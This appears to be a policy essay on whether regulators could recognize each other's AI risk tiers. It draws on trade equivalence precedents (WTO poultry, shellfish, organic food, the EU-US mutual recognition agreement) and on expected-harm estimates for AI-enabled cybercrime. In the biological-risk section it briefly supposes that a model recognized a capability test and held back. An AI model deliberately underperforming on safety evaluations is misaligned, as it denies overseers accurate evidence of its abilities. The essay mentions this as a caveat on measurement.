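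The United States admits poultry only from countries whose inspection systems its Department of Agriculture has found equivalent. China was seeking that status when Congress passed Section 727 of a 2009 spending law, which, according to the WTO's summary of the dispute, barred the department from using funds to allow Chinese poultry into the country. This stopped the process without any finding about Chinese inspection. In a statement explaining the section, Congress cited "very serious concerns about contaminated foods from China".

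China brought a complaint, and in 2010 a WTO panel ruled in its favour. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the breaches included failing to base measures on scientific evidence and a risk assessment, and making unjustifiable distinctions in levels of protection that result in discrimination. Gruszczynski (2017), in *United States*, a commentary on the case, makes the wider point that a measure tied to an equivalence procedure must satisfy the rest of the agreement as well as Article 4.

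China's victory was narrow because the panel decided only that the United States could not block the question in this way, not that Chinese inspection was as good as American inspection. The WTO (2010) noted that Section 727 had expired by the time it adopted the report, and China worried that later spending laws might have the same effect. An AI regulator that rejected every Chinese developer's tiers without examining them would be acting much as Congress did, but WTO rulings on food would not bind it.

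An equivalence finding can take a long time even between friendly governments with capable inspectors, as it did for shellfish traded between the EU and the United States. Oysters, mussels and clams collect bacteria from the water they filter, so both the EU and the United States classify the areas where growers may harvest them. American regulators mainly test the water for bacteria that indicate sewage, while European regulators test the flesh of the shellfish. Trade in live shellfish between the two had stopped by 2011.

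The US Food and Drug Administration proposed an equivalence finding in March 2018 and made it final in September 2020. It covered the European system only as Spain and the Netherlands applied it, and only with additional controls. Trade resumed in February 2022, initially between those two countries and the states of Massachusetts and Washington. It had been stopped for more than a decade, including almost four years after the proposal. The two sides were comparing tests for a well-understood hazard, with laboratory methods that both trusted.

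Recognition went faster for organic food because each side could exclude products it would not accept. Since June 2012, the EU and the United States have let producers certified under one system sell their products as organic in the other. The EU allowed farmers to treat sick animals with antibiotics, which American organic rules prohibit, so the United States refused to admit products from treated animals as organic. American rules let orchards use antibiotics against fire blight, a bacterial disease, so the EU excluded apples and pears from treated trees. The United States stopped allowing this use in 2014. The arrangement also left out farmed fish and other aquatic animals.

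Excluding the disagreements made a broad arrangement possible but did not protect it from a change of policy. The EU's newer organic regulation, which has applied since 2022, replaces unilateral recognition of other countries' rules with trade agreements. It ends existing recognitions, including the American one, on 31 December 2026, a year later than the 2018 text set. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that products made under rules that are only equivalent to the EU's cannot carry the EU's organic logo. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the existing recognitions to the end of 2036.

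Similar exceptions would suit AI tiers. A regulator could accept a developer's tier for known biological weapons but not its tier for cyberattacks. But the organic arrangement compares farming methods, and each government could see from the written rules which practices it objected to, without having to estimate how many people would fall ill.

### The harm definitions in AI laws and frameworks

An equivalence finding on AI would have to start with the recognizing party's level of protection. Most AI laws and frameworks come closest to stating one when they define the harm they are meant to prevent.

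| | People | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of certain kinds |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None on the number of incidents |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No number | No number | Generally the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats" |

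If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, OpenAI's line is at least 40 times as high as the states' line in people and 200 times as high in dollars. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its safety measures also address many less severe harms, but its capability thresholds are about severe harm. A model that made an attack with 200 deaths more likely would matter under California's law, but that risk might not count when OpenAI decides whether the model is at High.

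The dollar thresholds also measure different things. California's covers property damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues point out when they try to compare it with yearly cybercrime totals. If criminals used a model to extort $100,000 from each of 3 million small businesses in separate attacks, the $300 billion total would be large enough for OpenAI's definition, but no single attack would come near California's $1 billion threshold. Conversely, one attack that destroyed $5 billion worth of power stations would exceed California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's.

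In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition, leaving legal definitions to its separate compliance framework. The policy is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold concerns weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A weapon that could kill 10,000 people would easily qualify under the state laws and OpenAI's definition but would probably fall below that threshold.

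None of these definitions sets a level of protection, because each describes only the size of the harm. Risk also depends on probability, as it does in the Codex definition. Two developers could both adopt California's figure of 50 deaths but provide very different levels of protection, if one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year and the other accepted only a 1 in 100,000 chance.

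The frameworks express probability only in words. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons depends on whether attackers become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. These phrases are perhaps no vaguer than Australia's "very low levels", which the Appellate Body accepted. But challengers could use data on fish to dispute whether frozen salmon was likely to bring diseases into Australia. There is hardly any comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks with which to interpret the frameworks' phrases.

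Under Anthropic's policy, the acceptable risk could also be higher for a more useful model, because the company considers in its risk reports whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks of training and deploying it. A country may also consider costs when it sets a food-safety level, but the level then stays the same while an exporter tries to meet it.

### Comparisons that fail without a stated level

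A recognizing party that has not stated a level of protection can still recognize a tier that is at least as strict as its own in every respect. If a rival's tier starts at a lower capability, requires no more proof before it applies, and requires stronger versions of the same safeguards, it provides at least as much protection. The recognizing party also has to check that the rival applies the tier as written, but it doesn't need to estimate deaths or probabilities.

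Few real tiers are related so simply. OpenAI's threshold for known biological weapons is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, since a model can meet it without helping to deploy them, but Anthropic's tier might still come with better safeguards. To decide whether strong safeguards make up for a later trigger, someone has to know how much risk each one removes and how much is allowed to remain. Unless a level of protection has been set, nothing determines how much is enough, and the recognizing party can only apply its own preferences.

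The same difficulty prevents comparisons between different kinds of safeguards. Testers can try the same tricks on two misuse filters and count how many succeed. They cannot use that count to compare a filter with a rule that only approved laboratories may use the model, because the rule may stop a terrorist who could get past the filter, but miss a corrupt employee at an approved laboratory whom the filter would catch. The cheese regulators could compare pasteurization with ageing because both affect the number of bacteria in the cheese.

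If Australia had not stated its level of protection, a panel could have inferred it from Australia's salmon rules. An outsider might try to infer a developer's level in the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards for Critical cyber capability, it showed that it found the remaining risk acceptable, but not how large that risk was. OpenAI may also have misjudged the risk, and a regulator that adopted the inferred level would make any such mistake part of its own standard.

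The WTO committee's "same effect" rule avoids some of this by letting the importer use its own measure as the benchmark. A regulator could ask whether a foreign tier protects people as well as its own does, without deciding whether either is good enough. But the regulator would still need to know how well its own tier protects people. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit for misuse, which would at least let both sides state their assumptions in the same terms.

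An unstated level also makes a refusal difficult to challenge. If a regulator has stated its level, a developer can present evidence that a foreign tier meets it. Otherwise, the regulator can ask for more each time the developer answers an objection, or accept a weak tier for commercial reasons and call it equivalent. For food, WTO law addresses this problem by letting a panel infer a level from a country's rules if the country sets none. California and New York could avoid the problem by stating how likely an incident with more than 50 victims may be before a developer has to act, but their legislatures would then have to defend a probability above zero.

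## Expressing different thresholds in one unit of harm

A regulator that wants to compare its tier with a foreign one needs a quantity that both tiers affect, as pasteurization and ageing both affect the bacteria in cheese. For AI misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm, the damage a model would add in an average year. Anyone who could estimate the damage that the abilities in OpenAI's High cyber tier would cause could put that tier on the same scale as Google DeepMind's.

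### The formula

The calculation starts with one type of attack, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. For that type:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success, measured in dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological attacks. If criminals make 100 attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

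Criminals would cause some of that harm without AI, so the next step is to calculate it with and without the model, subtract, and add up the differences for every type of attack:

added harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

AI can raise any of the three terms. If a model doubled the attempts to 200 and raised the chance of success to 15 percent, expected harm would rise to $30 million, $20 million of it due to the model.

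The final step multiplies the added harm by a number, s, that depends on how the developer releases the model. The value of s is 1 for a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model over the internet. It is lower if the developer screens requests or customers. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Two models with the same abilities can therefore have very different expected harm, depending on how they are released and safeguarded.

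### Cyberattacks in dollars

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide it among ten types of crime.

For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that the model leads to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these 5,000 extra attempts succeed, based on Mythos Preview completing a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten trials. The result is 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm. The added harm from all ten types comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is on a public API.

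They compare this with the $1 billion in California's law, but only as a rough marker. That figure is for a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes far too small to qualify. The $500 billion total also includes companies' spending on defence.

The 90 percent confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result rises or falls in proportion:

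| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
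| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

With a $100 billion baseline, public access still adds far more than $1 billion in harm, but the safeguards don't need to reduce exposure as much. They would have to cut it to about 7 percent of the public level to bring the added harm down to $1 billion, compared with 1.5 percent under the central estimate.

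### Which inputs are guesses

Only the $500 billion total and the test results come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the split among the ten types of crime to add up to that total. They also chose the increases in attempts, the success rates for every crime that the simulated attack does not represent, and all the values of s, and they call these numbers illustrative. The result for vetted customers depends entirely on guesses that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1 percent for unskilled criminals and 9 percent for states. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion, an error of less than a factor of two in those guesses would be enough to push the harm past $1 billion.

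The calculation is also narrower than the formula because it counts only the extra attempts and assumes that existing criminals succeed no more often than before. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60 percent of the time, the added harm for that crime would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Including existing attempts in this way for all six types of crime where the model raises the success rate would bring the total to roughly $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that prevented half of the added harm from the most common crimes, such as phishing and email fraud, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

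A more serious problem for comparing tiers is that almost three quarters of the headline figure comes from common crimes that the test does not measure. A model that failed every trial of the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, so a regulator with a $1 billion limit would treat it the same as one that usually succeeded.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer strengthen its cyber safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and the number of trials fixed in advance. The number of trials matters because two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. They base this threshold on a test score rather than on the dollar estimates, which they use mainly to explain why crossing it matters.

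### Why biological risk has no number

The same formula gives no figure for biological weapons. Terrorists so rarely attempt sophisticated biological attacks that N is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Crime data can eventually reveal errors in estimates of ransomware losses, but there are no outcomes against which to check experts' estimates of the chance that a biological attack would succeed.

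Tests do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found none that covers a whole attack, has been validated by several parties, and has not already been mastered by the best models. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which compare the plans people write with and without a model. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The figures do not show a clear trend, because the samples were small and the later model may have recognized the test and held back. An earlier RAND exercise (Mouton and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI of the time.

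Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a threshold might look like once the evidence exists. Safeguards would apply when pooled expert estimates showed that a model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by a set factor, such as two. That threshold would also be higher than the one in the state laws, because it concerns mass casualties, as the companies' thresholds do.

Until then, two parties can compare their biological tiers only by their wording, their safeguards and expert opinion.

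### AI research and the rate of progress

Automating AI research does not harm anyone directly, but it could bring other dangers sooner, before anyone has prepared for them. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of AI progress instead of harm, and propose a shared threshold of five times the usual rate for at least three months.

The companies' own thresholds can be compared by how many months ahead of trend a company would end up. OpenAI's Critical tier describes a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months". If that means three months, a company would make 15 months' progress in three and end up 12 months ahead. Anthropic's threshold describes a doubling over a year, so a company would make 24 months' progress in 12 and also end up 12 months ahead. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either threshold.

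To measure progress, they use a composite index of benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier Claude models had gained about 16 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, so the model did not cross the shared threshold.

The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds match only at that point. A company that progressed at three times the usual rate for a year would be 24 months ahead, twice the lead Anthropic's threshold requires, but would never reach the shared threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding version so that every company could accept it.

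The match also depends on wording that Anthropic has since changed. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.2 of its policy, which did not yet compare progress with the fastest earlier rate. If that rate had been, say, 1.5 times the trend, Anthropic's threshold would now put a company 24 months ahead, while OpenAI's would still put it 12 months ahead. The scores for the two Claude models came from Anthropic, which used its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's public index. A faster rise in the index also does not show that AI caused it, since a company might have bought more computing power.

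### The case for common tiers

Some experts want to go beyond translating between frameworks and have everyone use the same tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held to prepare a "gold standard" for such tiers. It suggests sorting AI systems by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause. For example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable.

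They mainly argue that the public bears the risk from all AI companies at once, and a government can't add up risk reports that are incompatible. If three companies each reported $400 million of added harm, and criminals weren't just using one company's model in place of another's, the total would be $1.2 billion even though each company was below $1 billion. A common unit would let the government see when harm adds up this way.

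Caputo and colleagues think numerical risk estimates suit cybersecurity best, because organizations already report many attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For loss of control over AI, they think the margins of error are so wide that companies should use scenarios instead, and fall back on capability thresholds if scenarios don't work either.

Under a "risk budget", one version of the proposal by Caputo and colleagues, a developer could use any combination of safeguards that brought the estimated risk down to an acceptable level, and auditors could check the result. One company might rely on filters and another on vetting its customers, and both could be in the same tier. Caputo and colleagues also consider letting regulators prescribe the safeguards for each tier. That might be better while the science is immature, but it would leave less room for recognizing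 different safeguards as equivalent.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members are beginning to agree on which dangers belong in a framework. All their frameworks cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI. But there is no standard figure for severe harm, and the members don't agree on a baseline. A fixed baseline avoids risk creep but could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals used weaker safeguards. The Forum thinks common practices across the industry could help.

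Anthropic calls on countries to harmonize their standards of evidence to prevent a race to the bottom, since a lenient regulator could accept an argument that a strict one would reject. In its proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends four risk categories for testing and a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, and encourages other countries to adapt the rest to their own circumstances. Two countries could follow this advice, demand equally strong proof from developers, and still accept different amounts of risk.

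Experts seem to support internationally harmonized thresholds more strongly than quantitative ones. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their average rating was 1.14 for international harmonization and 0.62 for making thresholds at least partly quantitative, on which about a third were neutral. They also agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set (1.23). They rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) but favoured separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22), so they were not rejecting limits shared between countries. The survey dates from autumn 2024, and most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts.

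### The risk of agreeing too early

Common tiers written now could entrench today's mistakes. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) considers two objections to a standard list of dangerous capabilities: researchers understand those capabilities poorly, so the list would be inaccurate and incomplete, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. The paper replies that companies could first agree on a list through a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and that standards organizations could then improve it.

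That would save time but let the companies write the first draft. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns against leaving AI developers to decide how much risk society should accept, though it also says that setting such limits properly can take years or decades. The shared threshold for AI research shows the problem, because it uses the least demanding of the companies' own thresholds.

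Tests can go out of date even faster than thresholds. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known hacking benchmark because models already scored about 93 percent on it, so a treaty that had named that benchmark would now be of little use.

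Differences also let governments learn from one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American states as laboratories trying out different AI laws. But it notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

Waiting to set thresholds has drawbacks too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection if governments can revise the thresholds and companies can set stricter ones. That answer is weaker for a threshold that is too lenient, because companies may treat meeting it as proof that they have done enough. The objection applies much less to a unit of measurement, because dollars and casualties will still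 be meaningful even if a test becomes too easy within a year.

### Sharing a measure without sharing a limit

Many countries measure driving speed in kilometres per hour but set different speed limits. Regulators could likewise measure AI risk in one unit and disagree about how much to allow.

Suppose two regulators both estimate that a planned release would add $3 billion of harm a year. The first allows up to $5 billion and the second up to $1 billion. The first can therefore accept anything the second approves, without either changing its limit. The second has to check the first's approvals before accepting them, because they would include this release.

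Suppose both have a limit of $1 billion, but the first assumes that cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and the second assumes $500 billion. The first estimates the added harm at $600 million and approves the release, while the second estimates it at $3 billion and refuses. Neither can rely on the other's decision even though their limits are the same, so recognition depends more on a shared measure of harm than on a shared limit.

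A shared measure of harm would still leave much disagreement about where to set the threshold. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, surveyed proposals for the highest tolerable frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people. They ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year, a millionfold difference.

Whether a shared unit counts as harmonization depends on what comes with it. The full proposal from Anterola and colleagues qualifies because it includes a common minimum. Agreeing only to express cyber risk in dollars per year does not, because each party could still calculate the figure as it liked. But that agreement would achieve little, because a useful measure also needs a common baseline and common rules about what to count, such as whether defenders' use of AI reduces the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers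 currently measure added risk against different baselines, so a common baseline would require at least some of them to change their methods.

Agreeing on a common measure of harm is a form of harmonization, but a much more limited one than adopting common tiers. The parties could use the measure only to compare tiers, like the "objective basis of comparison" in the Codex guidelines on food. OpenAI could keep High and Critical for its own decisions and still calculate the expected harm each implies.

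For now, the cyber estimates are good enough to show only large differences in harm. In the central estimate, publishing a model's weights adds more than 400 times as much harm as offering it to vetted customers, so the ranking would hold even if one of the figures were wrong by a factor of ten. A public API adds less than twice as much harm as a filtered one, a difference too small for a regulator to rely on.

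## The EU-US mutual recognition agreement

Regulators that measure risk in the same unit still have to trust each other's measurements. The United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, faced that problem with ordinary goods in the 1990s. They signed their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December. It covered six groups of products, including telephones, pleasure boats and medicines, under one set of general terms. The parts covering three of these groups never went into operation as written, and one of those three worked only after the two sides rewrote it nearly twenty years later.

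Much of the pressure for the agreement came from business. The Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum of chief executives from both sides, campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the savings at more than $1.5 billion. The governments agreed only to accept each other's tests, and kept their own standards.

### What each side accepted

Under the agreement, a laboratory in one territory could check products against the other's rules. For example, a German laboratory could test a cordless telephone against American radio rules and certify it, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would accept the result without testing the telephone again.

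Under Article 4, the agreement does not commit either side to accepting the other's standards, and Article 15 leaves each side free to choose its own level of protection. The parties therefore avoided the hardest question in the WTO's food agreement, which is whether a different rule protects people equally well. For most of the six product groups, they only had to decide whether the other side's laboratories were competent.

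Each government nominated its own laboratories and certifiers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did most of this work in the United States, and national ministries and agencies did it in Europe. The other side then had 60 days to accept a nominee or object to it. Objections required documented evidence about the laboratory's competence or compliance. A Joint Committee kept the list of accepted nominees. Each side had one vote on the committee, and decisions had to be unanimous.

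A party that lost confidence in a listed laboratory had to explain why in writing, and the laboratory could reply. If the committees could not agree within about three weeks, the complaining party could have the laboratory suspended. Disagreement therefore left a laboratory unrecognized, whether it was new or already listed. This protected people in the importing country, but it also let a reluctant regulator block recognition by refusing to agree.

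The importing side's regulators also had protections of their own. They could still recall or ban a dangerous product, as long as they gave the other side their reasons within fifteen days. Either side could end the whole agreement or a single annex with six months' notice. Recognition did not extend to third countries, so if the EU accepted Canadian laboratories under a separate agreement, the United States did not have to accept them.

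European officials at first doubted that American regulators could vouch for American laboratories, because the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting them. NIST set one up in response, according to *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005). The EU also insisted that governments make the final commitments even where private bodies did the testing.

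A separate annex set out the details for each group of products, with a trial period for the two sides to get to know each other's systems. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD study, traces what happened to each annex up to 2016. The table adds the later replacement of the medicines annex.

| Annex | American regulator | Planned trial period | Outcome |
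|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | FCC | 24 months | In operation since 14 December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | 24 months | In operation since 14 December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | 18 months | In operation from 1 June 2000, unused since 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 24 months | Never in operation |
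| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years | Trial extended by two years, defunct in 2003 |
| Medicines inspection | FDA | 3 years | Never in operation as written, replaced in 2017 |

Excluding boats, the annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade the agreement was meant to help, based on 1995 figures.

### Telephones, interference and boats

Rules on electromagnetic compatibility keep electronic devices from interfering with one another, so they apply to much of the same equipment as the telecoms rules. During the trial period for both annexes, regulators evaluated test reports from the other side's laboratories and had to decide on approval within six weeks. The FCC could therefore judge a foreign laboratory's work before having to rely on it. By June 2001, the United States had designated 23 laboratories and certifiers for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic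 compatibility.

Manufacturers wanted these annexes. Telecoms equipment has to work on shared networks, so much of it already followed international standards, and companies that shipped parts back and forth across the Atlantic lost time at each check. Until 1998, only the FCC could certify new telecoms equipment. It then began to let private laboratories do so, which gave European laboratories an equivalent American role to take on. NIST still supports both annexes.

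Even so, the benefits of the telecoms annex were probably modest. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that, with the annex working, regulatory barriers still added 19.1 percent to the cost of American telecoms equipment sold in Europe and 22.9 percent to the cost of European equipment sold in the United States. Most of that cost came from differences between the rules themselves, which the annex did not change. In 1998, the EU also began to let telecoms manufacturers declare their own products compliant, so American exporters had less need of a recognized laboratory.

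The boats annex went into operation first, but hardly anyone used it. The US Coast Guard already let boat builders certify their own boats, while the EU required an approved body to do it. American builders mostly kept using the European bodies they knew, and only one American laboratory applied to join the list of approved bodies. The EU later added emissions and noise rules to its safety rules for boats, but the annex covered only safety, and it has not been in operation since 2006.

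### Electrical safety and medical devices

Many electrical products used in American workplaces must carry the mark of an OSHA-approved laboratory. In Europe, manufacturers of comparable products could declare compliance themselves. American exporters therefore gained little from the electrical annex, while European exporters stood to gain a lot if OSHA approved laboratories near their factories.

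Under the annex, a European authority would assess a European laboratory using OSHA's procedures and send OSHA the complete file. OSHA would decide whether to approve the laboratory, but it was to rely on the European authorities for site visits.

Each side had a fair complaint about how this worked. The EU passed on applications from its fifteen member states without significant review, and most were not in English. OSHA rejected several because of the language or because they were incomplete. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, which went against the agreement's text, and in October 2000 it began charging for the work. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working sectoral committee could have sorted out the translations and missing documents. But better paperwork might not have settled the dispute over visits, which was about whether OSHA would trust a European inspection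 at all.

The dispute threatened the other annexes too. Under the treaty, telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility could move beyond the trial stage only after a representative number of laboratories had been accepted for electrical safety. Both went ahead anyway in December 2000. In 2002, the press reported that the EU might suspend or leave the electrical annex, but neither side formally ended it. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, was still seeking an agreement that would make European laboratories eligible for OSHA approval. In 2023, OSHA required an approved laboratory's mark on 37 categories of products in the 27 states and territories where it had direct authority.

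Under the medical-device annex, European testing bodies would have inspected factories and evaluated some lower-risk devices for the FDA, and American bodies would have done the same for Europe. To qualify, a body had to submit enough adequate reports during a trial period, and the two sides would decide together in the final six months which bodies had qualified. They extended the trial by two years but never finished the planned training and joint work, and by 2003 the annex was defunct. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute this to different regulatory cultures and different views of how much it was worth spending to reduce risks to patients. The regulators continued to cooperate informally, and the FDA could still recognize foreign laboratories on its own initiative.

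TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer groups, called it unacceptable for the device annex to shift public regulators' duties to private bodies in another country. A patient harmed by a badly evaluated device would have little influence over the foreign company that had approved it. The groups also feared that tying the two systems together would make it harder for either to raise its standards. The boats annex is evidence against this, since the EU extended its rules and the annex fell into disuse, but companies had little to lose in that case.

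### Medicines: the first attempt

Regulators inspect medicine factories for "good manufacturing practice", which includes clean equipment, quality control and accurate records. Before the agreement, a factory in Ireland that exported to the United States could face Irish inspectors and then FDA inspectors checking much the same things.

The 1998 medicines annex was more ambitious than the others, because each side had to judge the other's whole inspection system instead of a list of laboratories. Even with different procedures, the two systems would count as equivalent if they were similar enough for an inspection report to show reliably whether a factory had met the relevant requirements.

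To be judged equivalent, an authority needed the legal power to enter factories, take samples and remove products from the market. It also needed qualified staff, protection against conflicts of interest, thorough inspections, and ways to find defective medicines already on sale. It had to show that it applied its laws consistently.

After a three-year trial, the importing authority would "normally" endorse reports from an equivalent authority. If a report was inadequate or there was serious evidence that a medicine was unsafe, the importing authority could ask for another inspection and eventually do its own.

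The trial never produced a decision. The parties had not agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice, so they printed both definitions in the annex with a note that they would revisit them. The work was also unequal, because the EU had to assess one American agency, while the FDA had to assess the laws, organization and practices of fifteen countries as well as the EU's own rules. The FDA required European officials to take part in joint training and joint inspections before it would recognize their country.

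The FDA said it had too little money for this. According to Gregory Shaffer's 2002 study of the agreement, which Correia de Brito and colleagues draw on, an FDA official also said the agency had refused to compromise its health mission to improve the balance of trade. American experts suspected that the European Commission was also ambivalent, because a close comparison might reveal inconsistent practices among EU countries.

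Canada, which had a similar agreement with the EU, assessed the same fifteen countries in less time than the FDA was given. Since a smaller regulator could manage the workload, the FDA's reluctance or budget probably mattered more. By 2002, the two sides had accepted that they would not agree. The European Medicines Agency's questions and answers on the agreement (EMA, 2026) describe the 1998 annex as "never fully implemented".

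### Medicines: the 2017 replacement

The regulators kept working together on inspections through pilot projects, and the two governments eventually negotiated a new annex. The talks took almost three years, according to FDAnews' *U.S., E.U. Agree on Mutual Recognition of Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), and the signing was completed on 1 March 2017.

Under the new text (European Union, 2017), the EU makes an "equivalence assessment" of the FDA, while the FDA makes a "capability assessment" of each European authority. The FDA therefore only had to find that a country's inspectors could carry out inspections that met FDA requirements, and no longer had to declare the country's regulatory system equivalent to its own. This is much closer to what the telecoms annex had required of the FCC.

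The governments also set deadlines, which are listed in *EU-US Agreement for Mutual Recognition of GMP Inspections Entered into Force* (2017), a note by the law firm Jones Day. The EU had to finish assessing the FDA by 1 July 2017, and the FDA had to assess at least eight European countries by 1 November. The Commission confirmed the FDA in June, and the FDA recognized Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom by the November deadline.

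The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that from 1 November 2017, European authorities stopped routine inspections in the United States and the FDA stopped them in the eight countries. Factories in the other twenty EU countries could still expect routine FDA inspections. The 1998 annex had also allowed the parties to recognize some authorities before others, but only at the end of a three-year trial, and it set no minimum number. Under the 2017 arrangement, a difficult assessment of one country no longer had to delay the benefits for the rest.

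The FDA aimed to assess all 28 of the EU's member countries by July 2019. It now recognizes the human-medicine authorities of all 27 current members, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, and has separate agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In May 2023, the EU and US extended the annex to veterinary medicines, for which the FDA has so far recognized 18 EU countries.

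The best available indication of the savings is the number of inspections before recognition. European inspectors carried out 129 in the United States in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA to Recognize GMP Inspections From Eight EU Countries*. Europe probably saved less work than this suggests, because the annex ended only routine inspections and the assessments themselves took work. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, wanted to send the agency's inspectors to higher-risk countries instead, so part of the benefit may have been safer factories elsewhere.

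The arrangement has also encouraged further reliance on foreign inspections. The 1998 text covered only inspections that an authority made in its own territory. In March 2023, EU countries agreed to a pilot to evaluate whether to recognize FDA inspections of certain factories outside the United States, according to EMA (2023).

### Why recognition worked in some sectors

Recognition was easiest where the rules were already similar. In 2004, the EU and the United States made a separate agreement on 49 types of marine equipment with little difficulty, because both followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations body. The same year, the European Commission reviewed its agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and others, and concluded that new ones were "not worth pursuing" unless the rules were aligned first. *Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia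 de Brito, 2015) explains that if rules are too far apart, the conditions for accepting a foreign test can become so strict that they defeat the purpose of accepting it.

However, recognition is easiest for simple or low-risk products, where it is also least useful, because a regulator may let the manufacturer declare compliance itself, and then nobody needs a foreign certificate. Correia de Brito and colleagues therefore thought that recognition in heavily regulated sectors would require considerable alignment first. The 2017 medicines annex came a year later, in one of the most heavily regulated sectors. It may support their view, because European and American regulators had been discussing common technical requirements for medicines since 1989. But the two sides still kept their own laws, and the annex requires only that an authority can inspect to the required standard.

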